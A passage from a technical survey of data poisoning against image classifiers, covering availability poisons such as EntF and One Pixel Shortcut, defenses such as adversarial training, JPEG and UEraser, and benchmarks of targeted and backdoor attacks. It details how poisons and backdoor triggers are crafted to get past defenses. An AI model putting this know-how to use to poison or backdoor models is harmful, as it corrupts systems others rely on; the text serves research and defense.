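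$$\text{push:}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_p}\|h(x+\delta)-\mu_y\|_2\qquad\qquad \text{pull:}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_p}\|h(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|_2$$

The push version moves each image away from the center of its own class. The pull version moves it toward the center of the nearest other class, y′. Both take 300 small gradient steps per image.

*(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wen, 2024), a dissertation by the paper's first author, describes the experiments in detail. Without poison, adversarial training reached 84.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The push version lowered this to 71.6% and the pull version to 73.0%. Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 47.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 52.0% to 41.3% on Tiny ImageNet. The poisons transferred from ResNet-18 to four other networks, including DenseNet-121, where accuracy fell from 87.2% to 74.4%.

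A much simpler attack did nearly as well on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy to 72.9%. It perturbs each image to raise its cross-entropy loss under the same robust reference network, without targeting a particular wrong class. The feature centers therefore add little on CIFAR-10, though they lower accuracy by another three to four points on the other two datasets. Earlier work had concluded that targeting a particular class makes poisons stronger, and Wen notes that the papers on ADVIN and robust error-minimizing noise had therefore left this simple attack out of their comparisons.

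### What EntF leaves of the guarantee

Wen says EntF succeeds because it breaks an assumption of the clean-risk theorem, that training can reach a low adversarial risk on the poisoned data. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't need that assumption, because every classifier's clean risk is at most its adversarial risk on the poisoned data. That bound still holds under EntF, but EntF raises the lowest adversarial risk the defender can reach.

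A small example shows how this misleads the defender. Suppose each input is a single number, with three cats at −3, −1 and 1 and three dogs at 3, 5 and 7. A cutoff at 2 separates them perfectly. An attacker with a budget of 2 shifts every input by 2 toward the other class, moving the cats to −1, 1 and 3 and the dogs to 1, 3 and 5. The defender also has a budget of 2 and compares two classifiers.

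| Classifier | Error on clean data | Adversarial error on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 2 | 0% | 67% |
| Always answers "cat" | 50% | 50% |

The theorem holds in both rows, but the defender sees only the last column. No classifier does better than 50% there, so adversarial training selects the useless one. On the clean data, it would have selected the cutoff, which has an adversarial error of 33%.

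The theorem is therefore more useful for checking a finished model's adversarial risk than for guaranteeing anything about training. Adversarial risk stays higher throughout training on EntF-poisoned data than on clean data, so the check fails. The defender then knows that the guarantee is weak, but cannot tell whether the data are poisoned or just difficult.

The example exaggerates how much the classes overlap. No classifier could separate its classes, whereas people can still recognize the objects in EntF's images. EntF's images overlap in the features that current networks rely on. A network that learned better robust features might separate them again, although the attacker could also use that network as the reference.

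### Defenses tried against EntF

The defender can't solve the problem by choosing a larger budget. The next table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different combinations.

| Attacker's budget | Defender at 4/255 | Defender at 8/255 | Defender at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 84.9% | 73.8% |
| 4/255 | 84.4% | 79.3% | 69.4% |
| 8/255 | 75.4% | 71.6% | 63.7% |
| 16/255 | 50.3% | 60.3% | 53.0% |

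Against an attacker with a budget of 8/255, adversarial training with twice that budget made accuracy worse, and training with half of it gave the best result. Stopping early doesn't help, because accuracy rises steadily throughout training and levels off too low. None of six additions to adversarial training helped, including JPEG compression, random noise and converting the images to grayscale. The best reached 71.9% accuracy, and grayscale lowered accuracy to 68.7%.

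Wen also tried defenses designed for this attack. A defender who knows that the classes overlap can remove images that lie close to images of another class in feature space. The best setting raised accuracy by less than one point, to 72.4%. A defender who knows the exact algorithm can try to reverse it by pulling each image back toward the center of its own class, which raised accuracy to 75.3%. With features from a network trained on CIFAR-100 instead, accuracy was 73.0%.

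Another defense uses the attack's objective to choose the perturbations during adversarial training. Its accuracy was 86.8% on clean data but only 73.0% on the poisons. Wen suggests the class centers mean little early in training, before the network has learned useful features.

These defenses recovered at most four of the 13 lost points, but the attack's designers also designed the defenses and tried only a few. In most of these tests, the defender had to compute features with a network trained on poisoned data. Wen argues that a defender with a clean robust network for the same task could use that network and wouldn't need the poisoned data. This argument doesn't address the common case of a defender with a large network pretrained on other images, which the CIFAR-100 test covers only to a small extent.

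Even a perfect filter could not recover much accuracy. With 20% of the images poisoned, adversarial training reached 81.4% accuracy, and removing exactly those images would have raised this to 83.7%. With 80% poisoned, removing them made almost no difference. The gap at 20% shows that training on EntF's images, unlike ADVIN's, can be slightly worse than leaving them out, but also that the attack does little harm when most of the data are clean.

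### Letting the defender choose the budget

A defender can also train at several budgets, including zero (ordinary training), and keep the best model. To cover this case, Wen optimized EntF's noise against three reference networks at once, one from ordinary training and two from adversarial training at 2/255 and 4/255. The table compares this hybrid with the other attacks on CIFAR-10, all with an attacker's budget of 8/255.

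| Poison | Ordinary training | Defender at 4/255 | Defender at 8/255 | Defender at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 90.3% | 84.9% | 73.8% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 25.7% | 90.5% | 84.9% | 79.8% |
| Adversarial examples (Fowl and colleagues) | 9.9% | 89.0% | 83.1% | 71.3% |
| ADVIN | 77.3% | 90.1% | 86.8% | 72.2% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 25.6% | 46.6% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
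| EntF, hybrid | 12.9% | 76.6% | 74.3% | 65.8% |

ADVIN has almost no effect here under adversarial training, so its earlier success depended on the large budget. Robust error-minimizing noise defeats adversarial training with a defense budget of 4/255 but not 8/255, and at 16/255 it raises accuracy by 12 points over clean data. This fits the toy case in which an attacker strengthens weak features enough to survive a large defense budget that would normally remove them.

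Against the hybrid, the best budget gives 76.6% accuracy, 18 points below ordinary training on clean data. Against each of the other attacks, some budget gives at least 85%. These figures assume that the defender can identify the best model, which requires some clean test images. If the validation images are also poisoned, the defender may rank the models wrongly.

### Newer ways to make the noise last

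Later attacks continue to move from fragile patterns to meaningful features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* describes DH, which hides whole images rich in high-level features inside the protected images so that common data augmentation can't easily remove them. Another attack, GUE, treats the attacker and the person training the model as players in a game and looks for noise at its equilibrium.

The survey also notes that slight changes to a network's learned weights can restore the performance of a classifier trained on unlearnable data, a weakness unrelated to the defender's budget. A method called PUE starts from this finding. Someone who protects photographs by making them unlearnable therefore has to consider what a trainer might do after training as well as during it. Most experiments with these attacks measure only the accuracy of the trained network before any such changes to its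 weights.

### Poisons that damage only robustness

Many developers use adversarial training to make models withstand perturbed inputs at test time. An attacker can target this robustness instead of clean accuracy. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), who had proved the clean-risk theorem a year earlier, study this possibility in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* and call it a stability attack.

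Their proof uses the toy case with one strong feature and many weak ones, again 10,000 in this example. As before, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 strengthens the weak features by raising their means from 0.01 to 0.03, but this time the attacker also raises the strong feature's mean from 1 to 1.02.

Adversarial training with the same budget as the poisoning attack removes what the attacker added, which is ideal for clean accuracy. But the resulting classifier still uses the weak features, which the defender wanted it to ignore. At test time, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can reverse all of them.

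| Adversarial training with budget 0.02 on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 84% | 84% |
| Data with every feature strengthened | 92% | 49% |

With 40,000 weak features, clean accuracy on the strengthened data would be about 99% and robust accuracy about 9%. Tao and colleagues prove that if the poisons instead move every feature toward the wrong class, adversarial training with the same budget still finds the robust classifier in this model.

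The defender can remove the weak features by using a larger budget. The weak features have a mean of 0.03 in the training data, so a budget of 0.03 brings their weights to zero, and a smaller budget leaves them positive. In general, the required budget in this model is ε + η, where ε is the attacker's budget and η is the clean mean of a weak feature.

The required budget may differ for other kinds of data, but 2ε is always enough for a guarantee. A perturbed test input is at most ε from its clean original, which is at most ε from the poisoned version. A search within 2ε of the poisoned version therefore includes the perturbed input, so the adversarial risk on the poisoned data is again an upper bound on the adversarial risk on clean data. As with the first guarantee, this bound is useful only if training can reach a low risk, which is harder with the doubled budget.

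### How much robustness the poisons remove

For real images, the attacker perturbs each one to lower its loss on a surrogate model, as with error-minimizing noise. The surrogate should be slightly robust. Tao and colleagues got the best results from one adversarially trained for ten epochs at 2/255, a quarter of the attacker's budget. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 when the attacker and defender both use a budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong test-time attacks.

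| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, no poison | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| SVHN | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

Clean accuracy rose on all four datasets, as the toy case predicts. A developer who measured only clean accuracy would think the new data were better than the old, although the model had lost 23% to 32% of its robust accuracy.

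In Wen's experiments, robust error-minimizing noise had almost no effect on clean accuracy when the defender trained at 8/255. Tao and colleagues found that it lowered robust accuracy to 33.1%, a result that was not measured in the paper that introduced the noise. Their own attack lowered robust accuracy to 32.8% when they also averaged over random image transformations. It took 36 minutes to poison CIFAR-10, compared with more than 22 hours for the robust noise.

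Larger defense budgets worked as the theory suggests. On poisoned CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a budget of 14/255 gave a robust accuracy of 48.6%, slightly above the 47.0% that a budget of 8/255 gives on clean data. Clean accuracy was 80.0%, about two points lower than without poison. Adding data augmentation to training at 8/255 helped less. The best kind, Gaussian smoothing, gave 40.1% robust accuracy.

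So the defender can undo this attack with modest drawbacks, but has to know that the data are poisoned. Tao and colleagues recommend budgets of about 1.5 to 1.75 times the attacker's, but note that finding the right one takes many compute-heavy training runs and that training with large budgets may need much more data. A defender who trains at 14/255 as a precaution also loses accuracy if the data are clean.

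The attack's effect depends heavily on how much of the data the attacker controls. Under a somewhat weaker test-time attack, training on clean CIFAR-10 gave 50.6% robust accuracy, and training with every image poisoned gave 37.6%. Poisoning only 20% of the images left it at 50.6%. Poisoning 80% lowered it to 43.7%, still better than the 38.0% from training on only the clean 20%. Tao and colleagues therefore have in mind an organization that releases a whole dataset for others to inspect but doesn't want competitors to build robust models from it.

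### Deferred Poisoning

Deferred Poisoning, a 2026 attack, uses a similar idea but produces models that seem to have trained normally. Ordinary availability poisons often leave a gap between training and validation accuracy, which can alert the defender. This attack avoids the gap, and the poisoned model has about the same loss on each input as a normally trained one. But the loss curves upward much more steeply around each input, which makes the model very sensitive to test-time attacks and even to natural noise.

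For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta)\ \approx\ \ell(x)+\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.05 and its gradient is zero, and a perturbation has length 0.5. If the curvature in that direction is 2, the loss rises to 0.30 and the model still gives the correct label a probability of 74%. If the curvature is 40, the loss rises to 5.05 and the probability drops below 1%. On the unperturbed image, the two models are identical.

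A filter that ranks examples by loss uses only the first term, ℓ(x), which the attack keeps normal. Adversarial training is a more natural defense because it trains on the highest loss in a neighborhood around each example, which steep curvature raises. But a developer who uses ordinary training and sees normal validation accuracy has no obvious reason to spend the extra compute. Measuring accuracy on slightly perturbed validation images would be a first check that takes much less compute.

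## APBench: availability poisons and defenses under one setup

Results on availability poisons are hard to compare because each team chose its own budget, network and training schedule. ADVIN, for example, used a budget of 32/255, while most other attacks use 8/255. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested nine attacks against eight defenses and four ordinary kinds of data augmentation, using shared code and four image datasets. The journal version (Qin and colleagues, 2024) has the same number of attacks and defenses.

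### What the benchmark holds fixed

In the main experiments, the attacker perturbs every training image in CIFAR-10 and the defender trains a ResNet-18. Six attacks can change each pixel by at most 8/255. Two others limit the overall size of the change, and the last, One Pixel Shortcut, can change a single pixel in each image by any amount.

All the attacks in APBench perturb each image separately, which removes another difference between papers. Some earlier results came from adding the same pattern to every image in a class, which is easier for a network to learn. In *ARMOR* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a ResNet-18 trained on images with error-minimizing noise reached 25% accuracy when each image had its own noise and 12% when each class shared a pattern.

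The training schedules still differ between defenses. The defender trains for 60 epochs with augmentations such as Cutout, 200 with adversarial training or JPEG compression, and 300 with UEraser-Max. UEraser-Max, which Qin and colleagues also designed, did best overall.

### The CIFAR-10 results

The table shows accuracy on clean test images. With clean training data and no defense, the same network reaches 94.3%.

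| Attack | No defense | Grayscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Confuse (the L2C attack) | 15.2% | 85.6% | 83.6% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 76.9% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 20.8% | 92.0% | 80.7% | 93.6% | 75.6% | 82.5% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 17.5% | 92.3% | 85.4% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 77.5% |
| Images pushed toward their own class | 70.4% | 63.4% | 85.2% | 88.4% | 85.9% | 81.5% |
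| NTGA | 22.8% | 70.4% | 68.7% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 69.7% |
| Adversarial examples (Fowl and colleagues) | 6.3% | 11.0% | 84.1% | 79.1% | 87.8% | 79.9% |
| Colored blocks | 13.1% | 64.7% | 80.1% | 92.8% | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.7% | 35.2% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 88.6% | 81.2% |
| One Pixel Shortcut | 14.7% | 19.9% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 66.2% | 15.0% |

Adversarial training restored accuracy to between 70% and 83% on eight of the nine attacks but failed completely on One Pixel Shortcut. JPEG compression, which takes almost no computation, did better than adversarial training on six of the nine attacks and was less than two points behind on the other three. UEraser-Max had the best result on seven of the nine.

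The table has no row for clean training data, so it doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy is due to the poison and how much to the defense. With adversarial training, the defense probably causes most of the loss, since its accuracy on clean data is usually only 82% to 85%. JPEG compression never exceeded 85.4% against any attack, so it probably lowers accuracy too. UEraser-Max reached 93.6% in one case, so it can't lower accuracy much itself.

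Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The benchmark also tested Gaussian blur with a listed standard deviation of 0.1 pixels, which gives neighboring pixels practically no weight and leaves the image the same. The blur seemed useless as a defense, and its results are in effect a repeat of ordinary training with a different number of epochs. Even so, they differ from the "no defense" column by six points for error-minimizing noise and eight for images pushed toward their own class.

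### Compression, augmentation and regeneration

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns and rounds the weight of each pattern. If the rounding step is 80, weights of 130 and 145 both become 160, so an attacker's small change to the weight disappears. The benchmark uses a quality setting of 10 out of 100, which rounds very coarsely and also removes real detail.

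*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) introduced JPEG and grayscale conversion as defenses against these poisons and reported that 12 attacks were vulnerable to simple compression. Grayscale works only when the poison depends on color. In APBench, grayscale almost entirely removed both kinds of error-minimizing noise but left accuracy at 11% against Fowl and colleagues' adversarial examples.

UEraser changes the brightness and contrast of the training images at random and shuffles their color channels. UEraser-Max makes K = 5 random versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss:

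$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,y)}\Big[\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \ell\big(\theta;\,T_k(\hat x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x̂ is a poisoned image and T_k is the k-th random change. This has the same form as adversarial training, but the search covers color and brightness changes far larger than 8/255 per pixel. The network has learned to rely on the poison, so its loss is low on versions where the poison still works, and taking the maximum tends to select versions where it doesn't. If a single random change disables the poison 30% of the time, at least one of five does so 83% of the time.

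AVATAR uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. It adds noise to each training image for the first 60 steps of a 1,000-step process that would end in pure noise, then uses the model to remove the noise. This replaces the image's fine detail and may remove the poison. The defender needs a model trained only on unpoisoned images.

### One pixel outside the budget

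Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, choose one pixel position and one extreme color for each class. Every bird image might have a pure red pixel in the same place, and every truck image a pure blue one somewhere else. For each class, the attacker tries eight colors at each of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image and keeps the combination that changes the class's images most strongly and consistently. The search takes about 30 seconds and needs no surrogate model.

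Adversarial training can't undo the change, because the defender's search moves each pixel by at most 8/255. If the attacker raises a pixel's brightness from 120 to 255, the search covers only values from 247 to 255. The original image lies outside this region, so the clean-risk theorem doesn't apply, even though this attack changes far less of the image than the others do. The colored blocks have an overall limit that corresponds to about 6/255 on every pixel, which is below the search's limit of 8/255.

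Adversarial training may even make the network rely more on the marked pixel, which is a strong feature like the one in the toy case but is useless on clean images. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, accuracy was 15.6% with ordinary training and 11.1% with adversarial training. When they moved the marked pixels onto images from other classes, the ordinarily trained network gave the pixel's label 72% of the time. The figure for error-minimizing noise was 49%.

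Other defenses work much better against the pixel. Cutout, which sometimes blanks it out, raised accuracy to 61.7%. Adding RandAugment, a set of random image changes, raised accuracy to 79.7%. JPEG also works, probably because a single pixel contributes only a little to each of the 64 patterns in its block. A defender could also find the pixel without training a network, since it has exactly the same color in all 5,000 images of a class.

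To close these gaps, Wu and colleagues combined the pixel with error-minimizing noise. They tried eight training methods on this combination, including adversarial training together with RandAugment, and none got above 46.2%. APBench does not include the combination, and Wu and colleagues did not test JPEG or UEraser on it.

### What the noise designed against adversarial training gained

In APBench, an adversarially trained network reached 77.5% accuracy when its training data was poisoned with robust error-minimizing noise, which is designed to account for the defender's search for the worst perturbation. It reached 82.5% with the simpler noise that this method improves on, a gain of five points for the attacker. Other comparisons at the same budget found smaller gains. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* reports 83.0% for the robust noise and 84.8% for the simpler noise, and the difference in Wen's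 experiments was less than one point.

Two attacks not designed to counter adversarial training did more damage than the robust noise. Deep Confuse reduced accuracy to 76.9%, and NTGA, which uses a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train, reduced it to 69.7%. The robust noise was also less effective than the simpler noise against JPEG compression.

However, Qin and colleagues prepared the robust noise for a defender with a budget of 4/255, then tested it against one with a budget of 8/255. In the original paper, the robust noise beat the simpler noise by 40 points when the defender's budget was 4/255, half the attacker's. The benchmark tests only equal budgets, where the theory predicts little gain.

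### Clean images, larger budgets and other networks

Qin and colleagues also tested four of the attacks with between 20% and 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Low rates did little harm, and even when 80% of the images were poisoned, accuracy without a defense did not fall much below 70%. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) shows that accuracy recovers quickly as clean images are added. With three newer attacks, it was between 76% and 84% when 5% of the images were clean, and between 88% and 91% when 20% were. Even 88% is higher than any result for JPEG in the table, so a defender with 20% clean images might lose accuracy by using JPEG compression. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reports an attack that still works when the defender adds clean data, so future attacks may not have this weakness.

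Larger budgets change the ranking of the defenses. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after Qin and colleagues raised the attacker's budget. They raised it by a third for the colored blocks and by half for the autoregressive noise, and doubled it for the other two.

| Attack | JPEG | UEraser-Max | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 80.7% → 56.0% | 93.6% → 88.1% | 82.5% → 77.8% |
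| Robust error-minimizing noise | 85.4% → 80.1% | 92.4% → 80.4% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Colored blocks | 80.1% → 42.8% | 92.8% → 87.2% | 81.4% → 77.9% |
| Autoregressive noise | 84.8% → 78.2% | 90.1% → 68.4% | 81.2% → 70.1% |

JPEG lost 37 points on the colored blocks, perhaps because the stronger pattern survives the rounding. Adversarial training lost at most 11 points on any attack, and it overtook UEraser-Max on the autoregressive noise. Qin and colleagues note that perturbations this large are easier to see, which makes the attacks less realistic.

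The poisons transferred well to four other networks, where accuracy without a defense stayed between 12% and 21%. JPEG, UEraser-Max and AVATAR still restored most of the lost accuracy. This comparison omits adversarial training, although the defender's architecture mattered a great deal in earlier tests of the robust noise.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the defenses recovered much less accuracy than on CIFAR-10. Clean training gave 72.4%, but JPEG reached only 32% to 41% on three attacks and UEraser-Max 42% to 63%. CIFAR-10 results may overstate how well these methods work on larger photographs.

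### Poisons that anticipate compression or augmentation

In each row of the CIFAR-10 table, the poisons are made the same way for every defense. The listed settings include no step that adapts the poisons to JPEG, UEraser or AVATAR. These three defenses date from 2023 and the attacks from 2019 to 2022, so the defenders could study the attacks first. A high score shows that a defense resists existing poisons, but an attacker who expects that defense might do much better.

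*Image Shortcut Squeezing* includes a small test of poisons adapted to the defense. Poisons adapted to grayscale lowered accuracy under that defense from 93.0% to 16.6%, so its excellent result against unadapted noise was poor evidence that it would stop an adaptive attacker. Poisons adapted to JPEG did not lower accuracy, which was 83.1% compared with 81.5% for unadapted poisons. This is better evidence for JPEG than anything in APBench, but it comes from one attempt, and the colored blocks show that a somewhat stronger pattern can get through.

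Gong and colleagues' ARMOR attack targets data augmentation. It optimizes error-minimizing noise on augmented images so that the loss stays low after augmentation. For each class, it picks the augmentation, such as a rotation or a contrast change, whose training gradient best matches that of the unaugmented images. The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a noise budget of 8/255.

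| Defender's augmentation | Error-minimizing noise | Robust error-minimizing noise | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAA (an automatically chosen sequence of changes) | 56.1% | 43.3% | 28.8% |
| FastAA (another automatic method) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| PuzzleMix (blends the important parts of two images) | 40.5% | 40.4% | 17.9% |
| Mixup | 33.7% | 31.6% | 21.2% |
| Feature distillation (modified JPEG) | 31.2% | 32.7% | 16.1% |

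Much of the improvement comes from better optimization. Against DeepAA, applying augmentation while crafting the noise lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 42.2%. Most of the further drop to 28.8% came from adjusting the step size. That adjustment might also strengthen ordinary error-minimizing noise.

On face photographs, ARMOR's advantage seems to depend on a larger perturbation budget. Gong and colleagues state that every method used 8/255, but their main result, 23.1% accuracy under DeepAA, matches their 16/255 result in the budget comparison. At 8/255, accuracy with ARMOR was 70.7%, well above the 42.6% with ordinary error-minimizing noise.

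ARMOR also held accuracy to 34.4% against adversarial training at 2/255, making it slightly less effective than robust error-minimizing noise, which held it to 31.5%. Gong and colleagues did not test ARMOR against adversarial training at 8/255, UEraser, AVATAR or JPEG at quality 10. The modified JPEG in their table is a much weaker defense than the benchmark's JPEG, since it raised accuracy against ordinary error-minimizing noise to only 31%, compared with 81% in the benchmark.

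UEraser's operations are public, so an attacker could include them in the same optimization, but none of these experiments tested such an attack. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to protect images from unwanted use, found that most evaluations of attacks also still assume an opponent who adapts weakly or not at all. For unlearnable examples, that opponent is the person training the model.

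## Benchmarks for targeted and backdoor attacks: results that depended on the test setup

APBench covers only availability poisons, but tests of targeted and backdoor attacks were just as inconsistent. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the original experiments for four well-known attacks on image classifiers, then changed one part of each experiment at a time.

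Two of the four attacks, feature collision and Convex Polytope, are targeted. Feature collision gives each poison almost the same internal features as the target image, while Convex Polytope surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. The other two attacks plant backdoors. The clean-label backdoor adds a small patch to correctly labeled images and distorts them so that the network learns less from their usual features. The hidden-trigger backdoor keeps the patch out of the training data.

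### What the earlier papers varied

The original tests differed in the number of poisons, the network, and the limit on pixel changes. Feature collision used 50 poisons against a variant of AlexNet, an old and fairly small network, and didn't limit how much each pixel could change. One of its poisoned cat images was unrecognizable, although the attack is supposed to leave images looking natural. Convex Polytope used five poisons among 500 training images, a ResNet-18, and a per-pixel limit of 25.5/255. The clean-label backdoor used 500 poisons and the hidden-trigger backdoor 800, each against a different network.

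The two targeted attacks had also been tested in only 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same pretrained models and mostly with a single pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials with random targets and classes. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
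|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Usual optimizer and data augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Budget of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on different data (CIFAR-100) | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Attacker doesn't know the victim's network | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target image mirrored at test time | 7% | 40% | – | – |

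Two entries match the original setup because that setup already met the condition. Convex Polytope used a ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor's poisons were crafted on a different network from the victim's. The 12% for Convex Polytope comes from the paper's detailed results, but its main text gives 19%.

Every attack failed most of the time under at least one of these changes, but which changes caused the failures differed between attacks. Training with ordinary crops and flips almost eliminated the clean-label backdoor, perhaps because its patch covers only 3 by 3 pixels in a corner, where a random crop can remove it. But a more realistic test doesn't always weaken an attack. For example, Convex Polytope succeeded every time when the victim model had been pretrained on different data.

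Using the same poison rate doesn't make tests comparable either. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images (five poisons) to 50,000 (500 poisons). Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Which attack appeared stronger therefore depended on the size of the training set.

They also looked at how many images one attacker could realistically supply. Among the first 100 Google image results for each CIFAR-10 class, no single source supplied more than 14. In a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes, an attacker who controls 10% of one class controls only 0.01% of the data, compared with the usual 1% in these experiments.

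### The standardized scores

The benchmark fixes the test setup. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 and crafts the poisons on a ResNet-18. When the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker gets 500 poisons. Gradient matching, which crafts poisons whose gradients imitate that of a mislabeled target, succeeded 45% of the time against a ResNet-18, 25% against a MobileNetV2 and 8% against a VGG11. None of the other five attacks exceeded 4% on any of these networks.

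In the transfer learning test, the victim pretrains a network on CIFAR-100 and then trains only a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's pretrained network, but 8.5% when the victim used one of two other networks. When victims trained from scratch, it succeeded 2% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, it succeeded 44% of the time against victims trained from scratch, compared with 32% for gradient matching, but with only 25 trials the difference could easily be chance.

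Such attacks can still work against unknown networks, despite their low scores. With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 17% of the time against networks the attacker hadn't seen, and 69% when the attacker crafted the poisons on several architectures at once. Experiments use a single surrogate to stay manageable, but an attacker with enough time could use several.

### Why weak attacks make weak defenses look strong

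Random crops and flips don't identify poisons, but adding them to the clean-label backdoor's original setup lowers attack success from 86% to 1% and raises clean accuracy. Someone who tested them only in that setup could mistake them for an almost perfect defense. Geiping and colleagues noted that most changes to the training procedure disrupt an attack that wasn't adapted to them. Gradient matching regained nearly all its success once the attacker included crops and flips while crafting the poisons.

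When an attack rarely works, a defense also has little to prevent. If gradient matching succeeds 8% of the time against an undefended VGG11, 20 trials with a defense that does nothing will show no successes about 19% of the time.

### Which attacks the defenses had faced

A survey by Cinà and colleagues matches each of more than 70 defenses with the types of attack its designers tested it against. It lists around 50 defenses tested against backdoors with a patch as the trigger, but only 11 tested against triggers with a natural meaning, such as a smile or sunglasses. Only about a sixth of the defenses were tested against more than one kind of trigger. The survey lists only one defense tested against patch backdoors whose poisons were made by solving the two-level optimization problem, and none tested against clean-label availability poisons made the same way. The last count seems to overlook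 adversarial training, which Tao and colleagues had tested against such poisons in 2021.

The defenses also assume different resources. Those that filter data or change the training procedure mostly need the training data and sometimes control over training. Requirements vary much more among defenses that inspect or repair a finished model. Some need clean data or the model's parameters, while others only send it queries. Cinà and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how much each resource contributes, so one defense may outperform another simply because it uses more resources.

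The list contains four papers whose attacks were designed to break published defenses and did. One, by Koh and colleagues, is about clustered poisons, and the other three are about backdoors. Of those three, one trains the trigger to leave less of a trace inside the network, another adds images that have the trigger but the correct label, and the last combines features of two classes into a trigger. All three backdoor attacks broke Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, and two of them also broke activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups of internal features. The list contains no such attack on a defense against targeted poisoning. A defense missing from the list may be strong, or nobody may have tried to break it.

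Cinà and colleagues also criticize the attacks' assumptions. Attackers usually craft targeted poisons for one exact image and then test them on that same image. A camera would never take exactly the same picture twice. The mirrored targets in the first table show how much a simple change can matter.

### A review of 183 papers

In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers tested their backdoor defenses in 183 papers published since 2018, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security.

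| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Released source code | about 80% |
| Relied on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | 73% |
| Used the full ImageNet | about 20% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker | 58% |
| Reported running time | about 5% |
| Measured how noticeable the attack was | 9 of 183 papers |

Many papers also left out clean accuracy, which defenses usually lower. At the AI conferences, about 65% of papers reported attack success but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At the security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%. The newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021.

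The 58% figure doesn't fit the paper's statement that researchers almost never test defenses against adaptive attackers. Perhaps many of the papers counted in that figure discuss such an attacker without running a serious attack, as happened with EPIC. Papers at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker more often (67%) than those at AI conferences (55%).

### How far the rankings moved

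Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defenses with their default settings against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. They used four network types and poison rates of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

On MNIST, PDB was the best defense, keeping clean accuracy near 99% and attack success below 10%. In PDB, the defender plants their own backdoor to override the attacker's. On CIFAR-100, NAD was the best overall. It fine-tunes the trained model on clean data, guided by a cleaner copy of the model. On ImageNet, only Metasift worked. It picks out a clean subset of the data before training.

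The next table gives averages over the networks and attacks at a 5% poison rate. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. Spectral signatures is the feature filter that stopped Bullseye Polytope.

| Defense | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
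| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 79.6% | 55.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |

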